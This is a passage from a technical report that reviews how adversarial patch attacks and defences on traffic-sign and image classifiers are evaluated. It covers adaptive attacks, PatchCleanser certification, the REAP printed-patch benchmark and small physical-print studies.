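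Appearance predicts this order better than success without a defence does. IAP's patches are the least visible by local LPIPS on the ResNet-50 (0.12), followed by masked PGD's (0.24), GDPA's (0.57), the Google patch (0.74) and LaVAN's (0.78). Under most defences, only the last two swap places. This fits Dutta and Zhang's explanation that defences find patches because they stand out.

A few success rates, such as IAP's 100% under SAC, are slightly higher with a defence than without one, possibly because the two rates were not calculated over exactly the same images.

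#### Attacks that take the defence into account

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) defines a non-adaptive attack as one made on the undefended model and then tried on the defended one. Dutta and Zhang's test uses this kind of attack. If the attack succeeds, the defence has failed, but if it doesn't, the defence may still be weak, because the patch may have some feature that the defence detects and a better-informed attacker would avoid.

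An attacker who knows the defence can still use the original patch, so the best adapted attack is at least as strong as the non-adaptive one. LaVAN's 0.3% success rate against Jujutsu is therefore only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. The achievable rate can be much higher, as IAP's 99.8% against the same defence shows.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences and found that attacks adapted to them could substantially bypass them, although defences with complex or random components held up relatively well. *SpaNN* (2025) introduces a patch detector and tests it against an attack designed to avoid it. The same attack also evaded other detectors, and two of them had detection rates well below those their own papers reported under adapted attacks. However, the adapted patches were less effective at fooling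 the target model. A ranking of adapted attacks should therefore count only patches that both escape the defence and cause the error.

A defence may also help one classifier and harm another. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tested nine common defences on GTSRB. Against a printable patch attack, JPEG compression raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points but lowered a small Swin Transformer's by 9.0.

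Their own method, LAMDA, trains a classifier to link pictures of signs with written descriptions. It improved accuracy under all three attacks on all four networks. But they had made the attacks using other networks and left attacks adapted to LAMDA to future work, so the test doesn't show how LAMDA would do against an attacker with access to the defended network. The reported accuracy on unaltered images also deserves a check, because it is 99.99% for all four networks, or about one error each if the researchers used the official test set.

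#### Certified accuracy

A certificate removes the need to guess the strongest attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a defence labels correctly and for which a proof rules out every patch of a given size. Saxena and colleagues measured it on GTSRB with PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image with blank masks. For their small network, they allow any square patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, an area of 2.4%. The defence has 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, spaced so that at least one covers the patch completely wherever it is. It works as follows:

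1. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it examines each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

To certify an image, the tester checks the label of the clean version under all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs of masks. If all 666 labels are correct, no permitted patch can change the defence's answer.

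To prove this, suppose that an attacker adds a patch and that mask M covers it. M hides the patch, so the classifier receives the same input as in the clean test and gives the correct label, whatever the second mask. If all the single-mask labels agree, they match M's correct label. If they disagree, a wrong minority label fails step 2, because one of the second masks is M, which gives the correct label. A correct minority label passes, because the label under M stays correct with every second mask. If the correct label has the majority, no wrong label passes, so step 3 returns the correct one.

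With a normally trained classifier, the certificate almost always failed on GTSRB because the central masks hid the symbols that distinguish the signs. Saxena and colleagues propose a remedy, mask-aware training. They trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre:

| Result with PatchCleanser | ResNet-50, normal training | ResNet-50, mask-aware | Small network, normal training | Small network, mask-aware |
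|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% | 1.7% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 96.1% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy under a non-adaptive attack | 74.6% | 85.7% | 72.8% | 80.9% |

The last row comes from patches made on the undefended networks, so an adapted attack could do more damage. The certificate limits that damage, so the defended ResNet-50's accuracy on these 2,000 test images must lie between 60.0% and 85.7% against the best possible patch. The certificate covers only a single square patch of up to 2.4% of the image, not the protocol's 8.2% patches. It also can't rank attacks, since the tester doesn't run any.

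### Printed patches

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built *REAP*, the largest realistic test covered here, with 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs. They worked out each sign's viewing angle and lighting so that a program can tilt, brighten or darken a digital patch to match. They checked the results against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, one with a printed patch and one without.

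They compared this benchmark with a simple digital test, in which they pasted a drawing of each type of sign onto street backgrounds. Each cell gives the success rate in the simple test, then in the realistic one:

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
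| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100.0% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The simple test overestimated attack success every time and sometimes ranked the models in the wrong order. With the medium patch, YOLOF was the most vulnerable model in the simple test, but Faster R-CNN was the most vulnerable in the realistic one. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between success rates in the two tests across types of sign. The lighting adjustment mattered most, and without it attacks succeeded 23 percentage points more often on YOLOF and 14 points more often on Faster R-CNN.

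All three models are detectors, and an attack succeeds when the model misses the sign, so the percentages don't apply to GTSRB classifiers. GTSRB consists of real photographs, so an ordinary GTSRB test is more realistic than one with drawings, although it still adds the patch without matching the photograph's lighting. *REAP* also doesn't test this report's ranking of attacks. Hingun and colleagues tried two attack algorithms, neither of which is compared here, and found no significant difference between them.

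They also attacked detectors they had trained on patched signs. Even when they made a new small patch for each sign against the trained detector, the success rate was only 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. Many defence studies lack this kind of adapted test, but the researchers still call for further research because the result surprised them.

#### Small tests with real prints

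The classifier studies that printed their patches are much smaller:

| Study | What the researchers photographed | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (PS-GAN) | One "speed limit 20" sign with four patches | Five angles, distances of 1, 3 and 5 metres | Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 17.2% |
| Dutta and Zhang | Objects from five classes, five images each | Varying viewpoints | 70% average untargeted success |
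| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | One "speed limit 35" sign with two printed bars | Four distances from 0.76 to 4.58 metres, four networks | 6 of 16 classifications correct with normal training, 12 of 16 with LAMDA |
| *ImageNet-Patch* | A joystick, a sandal and a lemon, with ten patches | Three positions per patch, 90 photographs | Accuracy fell on 14 of 15 networks |

None of these tests can rank attacks, because each used only one attack method. The PS-GAN result shows a large effect on one sign, but doesn't show how well the attack would work on others. The 17.2% matches 11 of 64 photographs. The 86.7% doesn't match any whole number out of the 64 clean photographs that Liu and colleagues describe, though it would match 13 of the 15 combinations of angle and distance.

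For the printed test, Dutta and Zhang used a variant that starts from a picture of a sticker, as PS-GAN does, instead of the image's own pixels. Their 70% result therefore isn't evidence about invisible patches.

The 16 classifications in the study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues come from only four photographs of the attacked sign, each classified by four networks. Even if all 16 were independent, an exact paired test would give a p-value between 3% and 18%, depending on how many cases both versions got right. The bars covered about 19% of the sign, and the researchers report no test with plain bars of the same size.

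*ImageNet-Patch* allows a more direct check, because it tested the same patches on the same networks digitally and in print:

| Network | Accuracy points lost, digital | Accuracy points lost, printed | Target label, digital | Target label, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 48.6 | 23.4 | 61.0% | 34.4% |
| AlexNet | 44.9 | 21.1 | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 40.8 | 28.9 | 43.1% | 23.3% |
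| Inception v3 | 28.4 | 58.9 | 10.6% | 15.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 22.8 | 11.1 | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| MobileNet | 19.6 | 44.5 | 1.7% | 2.2% |

The order by targeted success is almost the same in both tests, with only AlexNet and Inception v3 changing places. The order by lost accuracy is very different. MobileNet lost the least in the digital test and the second most in print. With only three objects, such a change could come from a single object that is hard for a network to classify when partly covered. Testing a harmless printed patch would have helped to show whether it did.

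The ranking of patches can also change with distance. In the stop-sign test by D'Urso and colleagues, the three large patches resembled a peacock, a dog and a bear. At 30 centimetres the peacock patch lowered the detector's confidence the most (by 0.359) and the dog patch the least (0.323). At 45 centimetres the dog patch had the largest effect (0.147) and the peacock patch the smallest (0.035). At 90 centimetres none of them lowered it by more than 0.013, while a plain white square lowered it by 0.088.

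### Matching the check to the claim

A comparison doesn't need every one of these tests, only those that its claim depends on:

| Claim | Check it needs |
|---|---|
| Attack A beats attack B on a particular classifier | A test of both on that classifier under equal conditions |
| A beats B when the attacker has no access to the victim | Patches from both methods, made on the same source networks and tried on several unseen ones, including a vision transformer |
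| A classifier resists patches | Strong attacks made directly on that classifier |
| A gets past a defence better than B | Both attacks on the defended classifier, with a statement of whether they were adapted to it |
| A defence is strong | Attacks adapted to the whole defence, or a certificate for a stated patch size |
| A beats B in print | Prints from both methods and a plain control on several signs or objects, photographed at the same distances, angles and light levels |
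| A patch would make a vehicle misread a sign | A test of the vehicle's full recognition system, including detection, over a series of frames as it approaches |
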